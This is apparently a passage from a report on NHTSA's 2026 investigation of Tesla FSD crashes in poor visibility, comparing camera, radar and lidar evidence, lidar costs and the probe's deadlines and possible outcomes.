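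The Star's *US agency deepens probe into Tesla self-driving technology* (2026) reports that competitors and many experts doubt that cameras alone are reliable enough in poor visibility. The K-Radar results support that doubt for fog and heavy snow. They do not show that Tesla's old radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes, because K-Radar uses a much more detailed type of radar and nobody has published a test of the old radar in those situations.

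In a driving simulator, *FogDrive* (2026) added radar to a detector that used cameras and lidar. Radar raised the detector's score at every fog density, but least in dense fog. A better radar might have helped more, because the simulated one faced only forward, covering 43% of the objects, and did not report the strength of echoes.

Cameras' cost advantage over lidar has shrunk. 试驾备忘录 (2026), in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, reports that car lidar costs around a thousand yuan in China and that cars priced at about 100,000 yuan now carry it. The article is labelled as AI-generated from public information, so these figures are only a rough guide.

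### The case in December 2026

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of Tesla's answers, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the individual crashes, from 12 August to 23 September 2026. The answers on detection distances and warning delays were still due on 12 August, and no public document gives those figures.

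The investigation was still open in early December. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that an engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months, which would run to September 2027, and is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall. NHTSA is also examining six more incidents that may be related. 试驾备忘录 reports that Tesla changed how FSD controls its speed in bad weather in version 15, released in November. Slowing down is sensible because it shortens the car's stopping distance, but the article gives no test results.

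An open investigation does not establish that a defect exists. On the day NHTSA sent its 24 requests, it closed another Tesla investigation, into unexpected braking in 695,000 vehicles, because it had found little demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). New crash reports do not settle whether there is a defect either. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal filings that list FSD or Tesla's older Autopilot as engaged, but redactions limit what the public can learn from them.
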